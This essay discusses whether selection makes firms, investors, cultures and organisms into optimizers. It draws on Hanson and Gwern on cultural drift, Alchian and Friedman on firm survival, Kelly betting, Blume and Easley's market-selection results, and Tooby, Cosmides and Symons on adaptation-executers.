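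### Why good firms do not multiply

Gwern argues that firms cannot copy themselves reliably, so the good ones do not take over even if bankruptcy removes the bad ones. This is why, in his view, today's businesses are not all descendants of a single superbly efficient company from fifty years ago. Every copy of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, plays as well as the original, so programmers can keep each improvement and build on it. Nobody can copy a company this reliably, because it consists of particular people who work together in particular ways.

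In terms of the Price equation, losses in transmission cancel the gains from selection. Gwern adds that a company may fail to copy even itself from one decade to the next, becoming sluggish as it grows until an outsider takes its customers. He thinks that, new technology aside, the average company is little more efficient than its counterpart of fifty years ago, and that the Medici bank's troubles resemble those of banks today. He gives no measurements to support these impressions.

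Hanson is more optimistic about business. In *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* (2026), on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that people can see most effects of a new technology or business practice quickly and nearby, so they can reject the many bad ideas and accumulate the rare good ones. The two views are compatible because Gwern is writing about whole companies and Hanson about practices. A baker can buy the same oven as a rival without copying anything else about the rival's business. But if a bakery's success depends on how two sisters divide the work, another bakery may have nothing to copy. Selection among firms should therefore improve practices that can be copied much more reliably than it improves firms.

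### Hanson on cultural drift

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that selection now works worst on the norms of whole cultures. Cultural evolution keeps behaviour adaptive only if cultures vary enough for selection to work on and face enough pressure to remove those that fail. Conditions must also change slowly enough, and people must not alter their norms too fast for reasons other than selection. Three hundred years ago, he says, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, which faced war, famine and plague. When one went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single dominant culture of the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die, and conditions change quickly, with the world economy doubling in less than twenty years.

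Hanson calls the result cultural drift. He uses the term for random wandering, as biologists do, but also for a predictable return to natural inclinations, such as laziness and selfishness, that older cultures may have held in check.

His account is consistent with the success of business practices. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, from October 2026, he proposes that every cultural feature has a minimum scale at which it can vary. A single company can try a new corporate culture, but everyone else punishes a family that departs from its society's basic values. Such values therefore vary only between whole societies, and few separate societies remain. Later that month, in *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, he summed up the problem as a breakdown in the evolution "of (not in) cultures".

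He has changed his mind about the main cause. In September 2026 he wrote that weaker selection, less variety and faster change no longer seemed enough to explain how quickly cultures had deteriorated. He now puts more weight on a change of attitude among elites in philosophy, politics and the arts, who saw the status that science and business had gained through innovation and began to pursue change in morals and customs too, even though such changes may take decades or centuries to show their effects on a culture's health.

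A reader's comment on the post listed practices that people had abandoned or reformed after seeing the harm they did, including wet-nursing and child labour in factories. The list is good evidence that norms can respond to feedback without the culture dying out. It is weaker evidence that norms respond to selection, because people gave up these practices when they judged them bad for children, and a norm that is good for everyone who lives under it can still leave fewer people to carry it on.

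Falling fertility is Hanson's clearest case. He also suspects that cultural drift is behind mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation, but a commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that low fertility was the only maladaptive trend he had identified. A breakdown of selection among cultures is only one possible explanation for low fertility. Fernández-Villaverde (2026) suggests another in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, which is that the costs of modern life make it cheap to have no children and expensive to have a third. According to The Freedom Frequency, which published an interview with him, he regards this answer as speculative and the puzzle as unsolved.

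Hanson accepts that old habits may have misfired under new conditions. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, he lists nine ways this could have happened, including contraception and pensions, and argues that weaker selection makes the errors last longer. He estimates that a correction that once took about 50 years now takes about 275. That figure is weak evidence, because he got it by asking five AI language models and taking a middle answer.

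Several of his readers doubt that selection has failed. One, on Overcoming Bias, saw a contest between selection at two levels. For example, half of 100 households might follow a norm of having small families. If they leave 1.6 successor households each and the other half leave 2.4, the next generation has 80 households from small families and 120 from large ones. If all children kept their parents' norm, the small-family norm would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. But if a third of the 120 households adopt the small-family norm because successful people follow it, the norm gains more through imitation than it loses through births, and rises to 60 per cent. The two effects balance when one in six of the 120 switches.

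This objection seems right as a description, and it weakens Hanson's use of the word "drift" more than his forecast. The arithmetic also explains why he expects insular groups to do well. He says the Amish and the Haredim, two strict religious communities with large families, are doubling every twenty years. At that rate a group of 100,000 would number about 3.3 billion after three centuries, if its birth rate held and few members left. Another post on Overcoming Bias suggests that capitalism, where he thinks selection is now strongest, might reshape drifting norms instead. In either case, maladaptive norms could last for generations before a stronger competitor displaced them.

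Gwern has less confidence than Hanson in selection among cultures, the older process that Hanson wants to revive. Large cultures often last for millennia, so few die, and each death tests thousands of practices at once, while fads and borrowings keep changing those practices. Gwern expects custom to do fairly well in farming, where results come regularly and causes are fairly plain. He thinks hardly any traditional medicine works, apart from simple treatments such as setting broken bones. But Hanson's small peasant cultures may have died more often than Gwern's large ones, and a norm about family size affects a group's survival more directly than a belief about a herb does. Hanson could therefore be right about fertility even if most customs never faced much selection.

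*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a post on the blog Nothing Human, accepts that modern culture is badly maladapted but doubts Hanson's forecast that a shrinking population will halt innovation and send civilization into decline. It quotes Robert Boyd, a scholar of cultural evolution, who argues that science and engineering now depend on specialised institutions and are less sensitive to population size than informal invention in villages was. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, said that his results were not a forecast.

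### When small effects add up

A defender of the first claim can answer that selection has plenty of time. An advantage of 1 per cent multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.01 in every generation, so a type that makes up 1 per cent of a large population will reach 99 per cent after about 920 generations. This reply works well for bacteria, which can go through that many generations in weeks, and for organs such as eyes, which stayed useful while many small improvements accumulated. For people, 920 generations is about 23,000 years, roughly twice as long as farming has existed. With an advantage of 0.005 per cent, the same change would take more than four million years. Few customs stay recognisable for even a thousand years, and the bakers' August holiday will not last for 920 generations.

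A defender can also say that what is neutral now may matter later. Godfrey-Smith notes that Kimura himself raised the possibility that neutral mutations contribute indirectly to later adaptation. A change in population size can expose a neutral difference to selection. An advantage of 0.01 per cent is effectively neutral when *N* is 1,000, because it falls below the threshold of 0.05 per cent, but selection can act on it when *N* is a million. A change in conditions can have the same effect. Whether a bakery heats its oven with wood or gas may make no difference to its survival for decades, but if the price of gas triples, bakeries that burn wood may be more likely to stay open.

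This second reply holds only if the variant still exists when conditions change, and drift eliminates nearly all new neutral variants. The reply also does not show that selection favoured the wood-burners during the decades when both fuels cost the same.

The first claim holds in a narrower form. Selection acts on a behaviour only if the behaviour is passed on accurately enough, and if its effects on survival or spread are large and lasting enough to outweigh chance, given the size of the population. Other behaviours may still spread or disappear, but they do so through drift, because they are linked to something else that is spreading or disappearing, or because people choose to keep or drop them.

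## What market competition rewards

If selection turns people into optimizers anywhere, it should do so among firms and investors. Firms make profits or losses every year, those that keep losing money close, and rivals can copy many of the survivors' methods. Economists have used this reasoning since the mid-twentieth century to defend models in which every firm maximizes profit. Later work has established when the reasoning is valid.

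### Alchian's survivors and Friedman's maximizers

In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on the full cost of production, rather than by the textbook method of comparing the cost of one more unit with the revenue it would bring. Economists then argued for years about whether businessmen think in textbook terms. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) recounts that Alchian later dismissed both sides as irrelevant because he thought staying in business depends on results.

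Alchian also doubted that "maximize your profits" could guide anyone. Suppose a second oven would bring the village bakery €10,000 a year on average but might lose it €30,000, while a new counter would bring €5,000 on average and never lose more than €2,000. He called it nonsensical to ask which of two such choices is the maximum. The bakers can prefer one range of outcomes to the other, but they cannot get that preference from the instruction to maximize.

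To show how much selection could do alone, he described an extreme case in which nobody reasons. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be travelling a day later, though none of the travellers knew. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed course. In the same way, an economist can predict the effect of a rise in wages even if every employer insists that wages make no difference to hiring. Firms that happen to use less labour for each machine will have lower costs, so more of them will survive.

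By the same argument, a firm's long life is poor evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players first have equal wins. Alchian estimated that a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years. An exact calculation gives nearer 80 and 8, but some pairs still last that long by chance alone. We can infer little about a bakery's management from its hundredth anniversary without knowing how many bakeries opened in the same decade.

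Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that natural selection helps to validate the hypothesis that firms maximize their returns. He reasoned that a business whose conduct happens to match informed maximization will prosper and be able to expand, while one whose conduct does not will lose resources unless somebody supplies more from outside. Stephen Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to publish, had made a similar claim in 1951, but only for markets where firms actively compete. In those markets, he wrote, only firms that have almost or completely optimized will survive in the long run, so economists can make predictions as if every firm knew how to secure the largest long-run profit.

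The idea that selection produces profit maximizers became known as "the Alchian thesis". Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, argues that Alchian carefully and clearly rejected it, and that economists misattributed it to him because they accepted Friedman's account of him. Levallois, who partly disagrees, traces Alchian's argument to the statistics of R. A. Fisher. He reads Alchian as believing that maximizing firms would gradually fill an industry, much as the fittest type comes to make up a population in Fisher's theory.

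Alchian's text partly supports each of them. He says survival conditions may push the surviving firms towards an optimum that none of them can know, but he warns that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms' responses will converge on what perfect foresight would have chosen. Kay has the stronger case, because Alchian's test compares firms only with their actual rivals. If every bakery in a valley wastes a quarter of its flour, the waste will not put any of them out of business.

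Even this weaker test works only if firms retain whatever made them successful. Edith Penrose in 1952 and Sidney Winter in 1964 saw it as a serious weakness that Alchian never made clear what plays the role of genes in a firm. If every baker picked new prices at random each spring, last year's most successful baker would have more money this year but prices no better than anyone else's. Winter and Richard Nelson later proposed that a firm's routines preserve its behaviour from year to year.

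Alchian named imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. Firms copy whatever the visible successes have in common, and he explained conventional mark-ups and advertising policies as codified copies. Copying preserves a practice but does not guarantee that it is the best available, and firms may fail because they follow a rule after conditions have changed. Alchian compared trial and error to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. If the mound keeps changing shape, the grasshopper cannot tell whether its last move was an improvement. These difficulties affect single practices, in addition to the trouble firms have in copying themselves whole.

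Enke's condition that competition be active also matters, because a bakery with no rival within an hour's drive can survive despite being wasteful, and one with a single rival may gain by harming it. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that when firms have market power, a firm may outlast its competitors by giving up some profit to cost them more. Suppose two bakeries would each earn €20,000 at the most profitable price. One cuts its price, so its own profit falls to €15,000 and its rival's to €8,000. If both then have an equally bad year, the rival is more likely to close, even though only the rival was still trying to maximize its profit. With a hundred rivals the tactic fails, because the bakery that cut its price bears the whole cost while doing little damage to any one competitor.

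### How little reasoning a market needs

Economists often cite orderly markets as evidence of rational traders. In 1962 Gary Becker showed that a well-known market pattern, that people buy less of something when its price rises, can result from limited budgets alone. Suppose each household has €20 to spend on bread and cheese and picks at random among the ways of spending exactly that amount. When bread costs €2 a loaf, a household can buy anything from none to ten loaves, and the average is five. When bread costs €4, it can buy at most five, and the average falls to two and a half. An economist who assumed the households carefully maximized their satisfaction would also have predicted a fall.

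Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder took this further in 1993 with computer programs that traded in an auction by naming random prices. Programs that could trade at a loss achieved, on average across five markets, about 78 per cent of the total possible gain from trade. When Gode and Sunder barred buyers from paying more than the good was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their cost, the average rose to about 99 per cent, roughly what human traders achieved in the same markets.

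If a loaf costs €2 to bake and is worth €5 to a customer, any sale creates €3 of gain, and the price only determines how the baker and customer split it. The restriction blocks sales that would destroy value, and the auction's rules, which match the highest bids with the lowest offers, account for most of the remaining efficiency. A market can therefore be efficient even if nobody in it deliberately optimizes or behaves as if they did. This helps economists who want to predict total sales from a simple model, but it undermines any inference that traders are optimizing because their market is orderly. Gode and Sunder also did not remove the programs that earned least, so their result does not show which traders would survive.

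### A bet that ruins the maximizer

Who survives depends on how gains and losses build up over time. Suppose a bettor can bet repeatedly at even odds and wins 60 per cent of the time. Staking a fraction *f* of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. On average, one round multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.2*f*, which is largest when *f* is 1, so staking everything every time maximises expected wealth.

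After ten rounds this bettor's expected wealth is 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times the starting amount. But one loss ruins them, and the probability of winning all ten rounds is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. The high average comes entirely from that small chance of ending up with 1,024 times the original stake.

In a long series of bets, nearly everyone wins close to 60 per cent of the time, so wealth grows at an average logarithmic rate of

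0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

This reaches its maximum of about 0.020, or 2 per cent growth a round, when *f* is 0.2. The table shows what happens to someone who starts with €100.

| Share staked | Expected wealth after ten rounds | Wealth after six wins and four losses | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €110 | €109 | 0.9% |
| 20% | €148 | €122 | 2.0% |
| 30% | €179 | €116 | 1.5% |
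| 50% | €259 | €71 | −3.3% |
| 100% | €619 | €0 | Ruin |

The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to stake whatever amount makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. The bettor who stakes everything makes no mistake in maximizing expected wealth, but repeated betting ruins them anyway because it favours long-run growth instead.

In a large group, this can stay hidden for a while. If 1,000 people each start with €100 and stake everything every round, about six of them will still have money after ten rounds, and together they will hold about €619,000. A thousand people following the Kelly rule will hold about €148,000. The reckless group has more money in total, and someone who interviewed only the richest people would hear that bold betting works. But after fourteen rounds, the expected number of reckless bettors with any money left is less than one. The implicit score of reckless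 betting therefore depends on when somebody counts, how many people started, and whether they count people or money.

Mistaken beliefs can also help in this example. One bettor knows that the chance of winning is 60 per cent but dislikes risk and stakes only 5 per cent of their wealth. Another wrongly believes that the chance is 65 per cent and follows the Kelly rule, staking 30 per cent. The second bettor's wealth grows at 1.5 per cent a round and the first's at 0.9 per cent. In 1991 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that irrationally overconfident investors could eventually dominate an asset market in a related way.

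Blume and Easley (2007), in their survey of this research, *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that De Long and his co-authors treated prices as set from outside, like the odds in the example, so the two groups of investors were not really trading with each other. If they were, the beliefs of the overconfident investors would move prices as those investors grew rich, and better-informed investors might be able to profit from the error.

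### When accurate investors survive

A market in which people bet against one another would fit the objection. Suppose that each growing season in the valley has a 60 per cent chance of being wet, and that villagers can buy tickets that pay €1 after a wet season or tickets that pay €1 after a dry one. Anna knows the chance is 60 per cent, but Bruno thinks it is 50 per cent. Each divides their savings between the two tickets in proportion to the probabilities they assign to wet and dry seasons, so Anna puts 60 per cent into wet tickets and Bruno puts in 50 per cent.

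Since both pay the same prices, a wet season multiplies Anna's wealth relative to Bruno's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and a dry season multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The Kelly bettor faced the same factors, so Anna's wealth relative to Bruno's grows by about 2 per cent a season on average. If they start with equal wealth and 60 of the next 100 seasons are wet, she will end up with about seven and a half times as much as he does. A wet ticket costs 55 cents when the two are equally rich, and its price approaches 60 cents as Anna comes to own nearly everything.

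This is a simple example of a much more general result. Blume and Easley found that among people who save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, as Anna does, eventually hold all the wealth. If nobody follows that rule, the people who grow richest need not be the most accurate. Building on this work, Sandroni (2000) proved in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that when all traders in a market are equally patient and some have accurate beliefs, only those who predict accurately survive in the long run.

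Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any Pareto optimal allocation, meaning one where nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Markets produce such allocations when they are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event, as Anna and Bruno can. The theorem also requires total resources to stay within bounds. Under these conditions, a trader's attitude to risk does not affect survival, unlike in the betting example.

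This happens because people sell what they think they will never need. Bruno is convinced that in the long run half of all seasons will be wet, so he is willing to trade his income in any future where the proportion is 60 per cent for more income in the futures he expects. Anna is glad to make that trade. The proportion turns out to be 60 per cent, and Bruno has already sold his share of the income in that future.

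Patience can reverse the result. Suppose that Anna spends 4 per cent of her wealth each season and saves the rest, while Bruno spends only 1 per cent. Her accuracy still increases her relative wealth by 2 per cent a season, but her higher spending reduces it by 3 per cent, so she loses about 1 per cent a season relative to Bruno, even though he is wrong about the weather. Blume and Easley's survival index for these economies combines a trader's patience with the accuracy of their beliefs. Anna may be making no mistake, since she disappears from the market because she spent her money when she preferred to.

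Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody can buy insurance against most of what might happen to a village bakery. Accurate beliefs protect people less in incomplete markets than in complete ones. In one case that Blume and Easley describe, irrational optimists bid up the price of an asset so far that rational traders consume more today and save less. This is the right decision at those prices, but it gradually removes the rational traders from the market. Sandroni identified an exception. Traders who combine accurate beliefs with the logarithmic rule are favoured even when markets are incomplete.

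### Firms that grow from their own profits

Friedman's claim was about firms. In 1957 the economist Tjalling Koopmans argued that if economists believe in profit maximization because of a selection process, they should put that process into their models. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) does this for an economy without random shocks. Each firm in the model has one owner, who foresees prices correctly, and the firm can grow only by reinvesting its revenue.

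The first half of Friedman's argument holds up fairly well in this setting. Suppose two firms have equally patient owners. If one firm maximizes profit, never earns a lower return on its capital than the other, and repeatedly earns a clearly higher one, the other eventually loses its share of the capital. But a more patient owner can make up for a worse firm, as among investors. A sole producer also survives however badly it is run, because the price of its product rises as its output shrinks, until the firm is profitable again.

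Friedman's argument also requires the economy to end up looking like one that contains only efficient firms, which may not happen. In one example, consumers want two goods, such as bread and cheese, in nearly fixed proportions. One firm makes mostly bread and the other mostly cheese. If the bread firm grows too large, there is more bread than consumers want with their cheese, so the price of bread collapses. The bread firm then makes a loss and shrinks, the cheese firm grows too large, and the next year there is too much cheese. These swings die out if consumers are flexible about the proportions, but continue forever if they are sufficiently inflexible.

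Inefficient firms can take over during such swings. Blume and Easley add two firms to the example, each of which makes a mixture of the goods. The two specialists together could produce more of both goods than these firms from the same inputs. Suppose that bread sells for €1.90 and cheese for €0.30 in odd years, and the prices swap in even years. These prices are invented, but the production figures below come from the example.

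| | Bread from one unit of input | Cheese from one unit of input | Revenue in an odd year | Revenue in an even year | Capital after two years, starting from €100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread specialist | 1.0 | 0.1 | €1.93 | €0.49 | €95 |
| Mixed firm | 0.3 | 0.7 | €0.78 | €1.42 | €111 |

If a unit of input costs €1 and each firm reinvests everything, the specialist's return averages 21 per cent a year and the mixed firm's 10 per cent. But the specialist loses capital over the two years while the mixed firm gains, for the same reason that the gambler who stakes half their wealth loses money despite favourable odds. In Blume and Easley's simulations, when customers are inflexible enough, only the two inefficient mixed firms survive. A newcomer with the bread specialist's better technology loses its capital, even if it starts with a third of the economy's total. If the two specialists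 merged and divided their capital sensibly between bread and cheese, they would drive the mixed firms out.

An obvious remedy is to let firms borrow, since an investor who foresaw the price of cheese would not invest in cheese in the wrong year. Blume and Easley find that if every investor forecasts correctly, inefficient firms get no funding and never open. Friedman's conclusion then holds, but not for the reason he gave, because no selection has taken place. If some investors forecast badly, the survival of inefficient firms depends on whether their backers stay rich. In one example, a misguided investor always puts an eighth of his money into an inferior technology, while the other investor expects the prices that would hold if everyone were rational. She takes over the economy only if she starts with more than 99.9 per cent of the wealth, because the prices she expects are wrong as long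 as he is still investing.

These models leave out bad luck, which can bankrupt a well-run firm. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, consider a firm whose earnings fluctuate at random. The firm keeps a reserve, from which its owner decides how much to withdraw, and closes when the reserve reaches zero. They define profit as the expected total of all withdrawals, with later ones discounted at the rate of interest, because owners gain nothing from money that never leaves the firm.

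The policy that maximizes profit in this sense is to let the reserve grow up to some limit and withdraw everything above it. Beyond that limit, another euro is worth more to the owner as a withdrawal than as protection against bankruptcy. Because the reserve can never exceed the limit, a long enough run of losses will exhaust it, and the firm will eventually have such a run and fail, with probability 1. A firm that instead withdraws a constant amount smaller than its average earnings lets its reserve keep growing in good times, so it has some chance of never failing.

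In the simplest version of the model the firm cannot change its earnings, only its withdrawals. If average earnings are *m* a year with variance *s*, annual withdrawals are *w*, and the starting reserve is *y*, then the probability of surviving for ever is

1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)

as long as *m* is greater than *w*, and zero otherwise. Suppose that the village bakery earns €30,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of €30,000, and that the interest rate is 5 per cent. The limit that maximizes profit is then about €107,000. A family that starts with this reserve and withdraws €20,000 every year has about a 91 per cent chance of never losing the bakery. A family that follows the profit-maximizing policy is certain to lose it one day.

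But with the same figures, the profit maximizer's bakery has an expected life of about 600 years. If the standard deviation is €60,000, its expected life is still about 120 years, and few real bakeries face the same conditions for that long. The maximizing policy is also worth more to the owners. With the first set of figures, its withdrawals have a present value of €600,000, while €20,000 a year would be worth only €400,000 even if it lasted for ever. So the theorem refutes the claim that the firms which survive longest must be profit maximizers, but it gives an owner who wants money no reason to stop maximizing.

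Dutta and Radner also ask whether investors would refuse to fund the cautious firms. They find that if some firms could earn more than the market rate of return, their entrepreneurs can pay investors that rate and have money left to spend on caution. With enough variety among new firms, practically all the firms that survive for a long time will be ones that did not maximize profits. Dutta and Radner leave open whether takeovers would change this, but a buyer who saw that a bakery worth €400,000 as currently run could be worth €600,000 would have a motive to take it over.

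### Productivity, profit and the bakery

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity. They would be more alike if competition quickly removed every firm that fell short of best practice. Chad Syverson reported in 2004 that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found in 2009 that the equivalent ratio in China and India was more than five to one. They estimated that if capital and labour were distributed among plants as efficiently as in the United States, manufacturing productivity would rise by 30 to 50 per cent in China and 40 to 60 per cent in India.

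Gaps of this size are hard to reconcile with Enke's view that only near-optimal firms remain in an industry. Some of the difference is probably measurement error, and some of the weakest plants may be about to close. The contrast between countries also fits a weaker version of the selection argument, in which competition shifts resources towards better firms, but more effectively in some economies than in others. These figures don't show what the plants' managers were trying to do.

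Productivity may also be the wrong thing to look for. A firm survives on revenue, which depends on price as well as output. Most industrial data don't separate the two, so a plant that charges high prices looks productive. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson separated them in a 2008 study of eleven products, including white bread, ready-mixed concrete and block ice, for which they had records of physical quantities. They found that plants which made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, and that new plants charged less than established ones. Differences in demand for plants' products affected their survival more than differences in physical efficiency did.

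The village bakery can therefore survive with an old oven and dough that takes a day to rise, even though it will make fewer loaves per hour of work than the supermarket's supplier however well the family runs it. Its survival depends on whether enough people will pay more for its bread. A bakery with loyal customers and a wasteful oven can outlast an efficient one whose bread nobody particularly likes. The family doesn't have to find the most profitable price for rye, as long as it avoids a long run of losses that its savings cannot cover.

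The family can also support the bakery with resources from outside, a possibility Friedman allowed for. Suppose its members own the building and accept €5,000 a year less than they could earn elsewhere because they like the work and the village. An economist would count the forgone pay as a cost and might conclude that the bakery runs at a loss. That loss doesn't reduce the bakery's bank balance, and it can continue as long as somebody in the family is willing to accept the lower pay. If the children sell the building or want city wages, selling the same bread at the same price may no longer keep the shop open.

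## Whether selected agents aim at what they are selected for

A practice can last because of an effect that nobody aims at. The village bakery's customers pay extra for its bread partly because the dough rests for a day. The family may rest the dough to earn that extra money, or because a grandmother always did. The bread tastes the same either way, so the practice helps the bakery survive whatever the family's reason for it.

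Biologists have argued over the same distinction in people and other animals. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, trace the confusion to people's habit of explaining one another by goals, which makes it natural for biologists to speak of the goal of evolution. Since some minds do contain parts that pursue goals, it is easy to conclude that organisms try to maximize fitness because evolution maximizes it. The premise that evolution maximizes fitness is shaky, since selection can lower average fitness, as it did among the hawks and doves. Even if the premise were true, it would not establish what organisms want.

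### Sugar and shared nurseries

The usual example is the taste for sugar. Among ancestors who often went hungry, those who liked sweet food ate more ripe fruit, took in more calories and on average left more children, so the liking spread. It works through sensors on the tongue, connected to brain circuits that make people want more of what they have tasted. The sensors respond to sweetness, not to calories or number of children, so people can enjoy a drink sweetened with saccharin.

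When sweet food was scarce and nourishing, an observer could not have told from people's meals whether they wanted sweetness or descendants, because either desire would have led them to eat the same fruit. Now that sugar is cheap, the two hypotheses predict different behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, helped to popularise the distinction outside biology, and the wiki of LessWrong, the online community he founded, explains it in *Adaptation executors*. If taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins and minerals might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. If people are adaptation-executers, who act on evolved tastes rather than pursue fitness, they will go on enjoying the cheeseburgers. The anthropologist Donald Symons likewise argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) that the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether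 or not it currently helps anyone to reproduce.

Tooby and Cosmides use the example of incest avoidance. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so selection favoured people who avoided sex with their siblings. People can't perceive genetic relatedness directly, so they seem to rely on a cue, losing sexual interest in those they lived closely with in the first years of life. This cue works well where parents raise their own children together. Israeli kibbutzim, or collective farms, provided a natural experiment by raising unrelated children in small groups from infancy. These children grew up without sexual interest in one another, though they would have made suitable partners.

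A biologist who assumed that people maximize their fitness would have to find a hidden benefit in avoiding partners from the same nursery. To show how easily one can be invented, Tooby and Cosmides suggest that strangers might make better partners because they are easier to deceive. On their own account, the avoidance may bring no benefit. Growing up together was a sign of relatedness in the families of the past, and children in the nursery grew up together without being related, so they avoided each other as partners too.

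They call the relevant past the environment of evolutionary adaptedness, by which they mean a statistical summary of the conditions that affected a particular design's success while selection was shaping it, weighted by how common those conditions were and how much they mattered. Many readers take the phrase to mean the African savannah, but the summary for the eye differs from the one for language, and each can include plenty of variation. The modern world can therefore match the past for one design and differ from it for another. Eyes still work because light behaves as it always has, but one changed condition is enough to make a disposition that depended on it go wrong.

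Symons gives an example of behaviour that plainly reduces fitness. The Efe, who hunt and gather in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis, and about half the men and a third of the women smoked. The anthropologist Robert Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Men who smoked heavily gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to obtain wives. Anyone who expects behaviour to maximize fitness has to account for this. Symons had no reason to expect smoking to be adaptive, and he thought it might reveal something about the brain chemistry that the drugs act on.

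### Can an executer also be a maximizer?

Some biologists thought that organisms follow a general rule of maximizing fitness. Robin Dunbar wrote in 1988 that the variety of social arrangements within a species comes from applying one rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different circumstances. Symons replied that no such rule could run a mind, just as a chess program could not consist only of the instruction to win, because that instruction does not specify which piece to move.

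The smaller problem of a bird eating berries shows how much information such a rule would need. Suppose a bush yields 30 berries in the first minute, 20 in the second, 14 in the third and 7 in the fourth, and flying to the next bush takes two minutes. A bird that leaves after three minutes gets 64 berries every five minutes, or 12.8 a minute. Leaving after two minutes would give it 12.5 a minute, and leaving after four, 11.8. Under the marginal value theorem, a general result in foraging theory, a forager does best to leave a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole environment. Tooby and Cosmides accept that foragers approximately follow the theorem.

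To apply the theorem directly, the bird would need to know how rich the other bushes are and how far apart they grow. It may instead use a cruder rule, such as leaving after ten seconds without finding a berry, which would work in one wood but not in another. The match between the bird's behaviour and the theorem therefore leaves open how the bird decides. Fitness is far harder to track than berries, because it depends on everything an organism does in its lifetime and the result comes too late to guide any of it.

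One can also use the chess comparison against Symons. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only executed instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it was trying to reach strong positions. Similarly, one might say that organisms maximize fitness by executing adaptations, and that they behave as they do in order to maximize it. On this view, they maximize *expected* fitness, and someone who overeats sugar is acting on an expectation, reasonable for their ancestors, that food will soon be scarce.

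Deep Blue, however, calculated a value for each position it evaluated and used those values to choose its moves. A person reaching for a biscuit does no comparable calculation. If the claim about expected fitness doesn't require one, it is hard to say what would count against it. It would cover people who take a contraceptive pill every day for thirty years, on the grounds that they are maximizing fitness with mistaken expectations. Symons called a similar claim a tautology, because it means only that, to the extent people behave adaptively, they must have machinery for producing adaptive behaviour.

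As-if maximization is still a useful way to describe organisms in conditions like those that shaped them, and it helped biologists find the rule for when to leave a berry bush. But it gives the wrong answer about the kibbutz, where a biologist has to know the cue, not just the quantity being maximized, to predict what will happen. Similarly, if the family at the bakery lets the dough rest out of respect for a grandmother, it may keep doing so after customers have stopped caring, whereas a family that did it for the customers would stop.

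Human planning seems to offer a way round this, since people can imagine the consequences of actions that no ancestor ever took. The anthropologist Paul Turke argued that consciousness evolved to deal with new social situations in this way. Symons agreed that people imagine and plan for possible futures, but he said they plan for such things as pleasure, self-esteem, status and sexual partners. Tooby and Cosmides add that planners have to sort each new situation into categories, which themselves have an evolutionary history. People's ability to plan does not determine what they want, but someone who came to want descendants above all could use it to pursue them with some skill.

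The human population grew from about five million to five billion in the ten thousand years before Tooby and Cosmides wrote, so on average people had been reproducing very successfully. Tooby and Cosmides reply that better food production and medicine explain most or all of the growth. These could have outweighed the effects of a hundred other dispositions that no longer helped people reproduce, because the number of surviving children reflects all of these effects combined. Competition for status cannot explain the growth, because people can rise in rank only if others fall.

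### Small families and their descendants

If people aimed to have as many descendants as possible, we would expect them to have more children when they could afford to. But prosperous people in industrial countries have fewer than they could raise. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, behavioural ecologists assumed that people in these countries were unlikely to be maximizing fitness, because birth rates were low and childlessness was widespread. This may partly explain why they studied such populations less than small-scale societies.

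Others thought that small families might eventually leave more descendants. Parents with two children can spend twice as much on each as parents with four. If the extra education and inheritance make the children richer, they may be able to raise more children themselves. If a couple has four children and everyone in the next two generations has two, the couple will have 16 great-grandchildren. A couple with two children would match this if each of their children and grandchildren had about 2.8. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains why the incentive to invest in fewer children has grown. Children no longer help to produce the family's food or income, and relatives are less available to help raise them. Lower risks make it more certain that money spent on a child will bring a return, and skilled jobs require long and expensive education.

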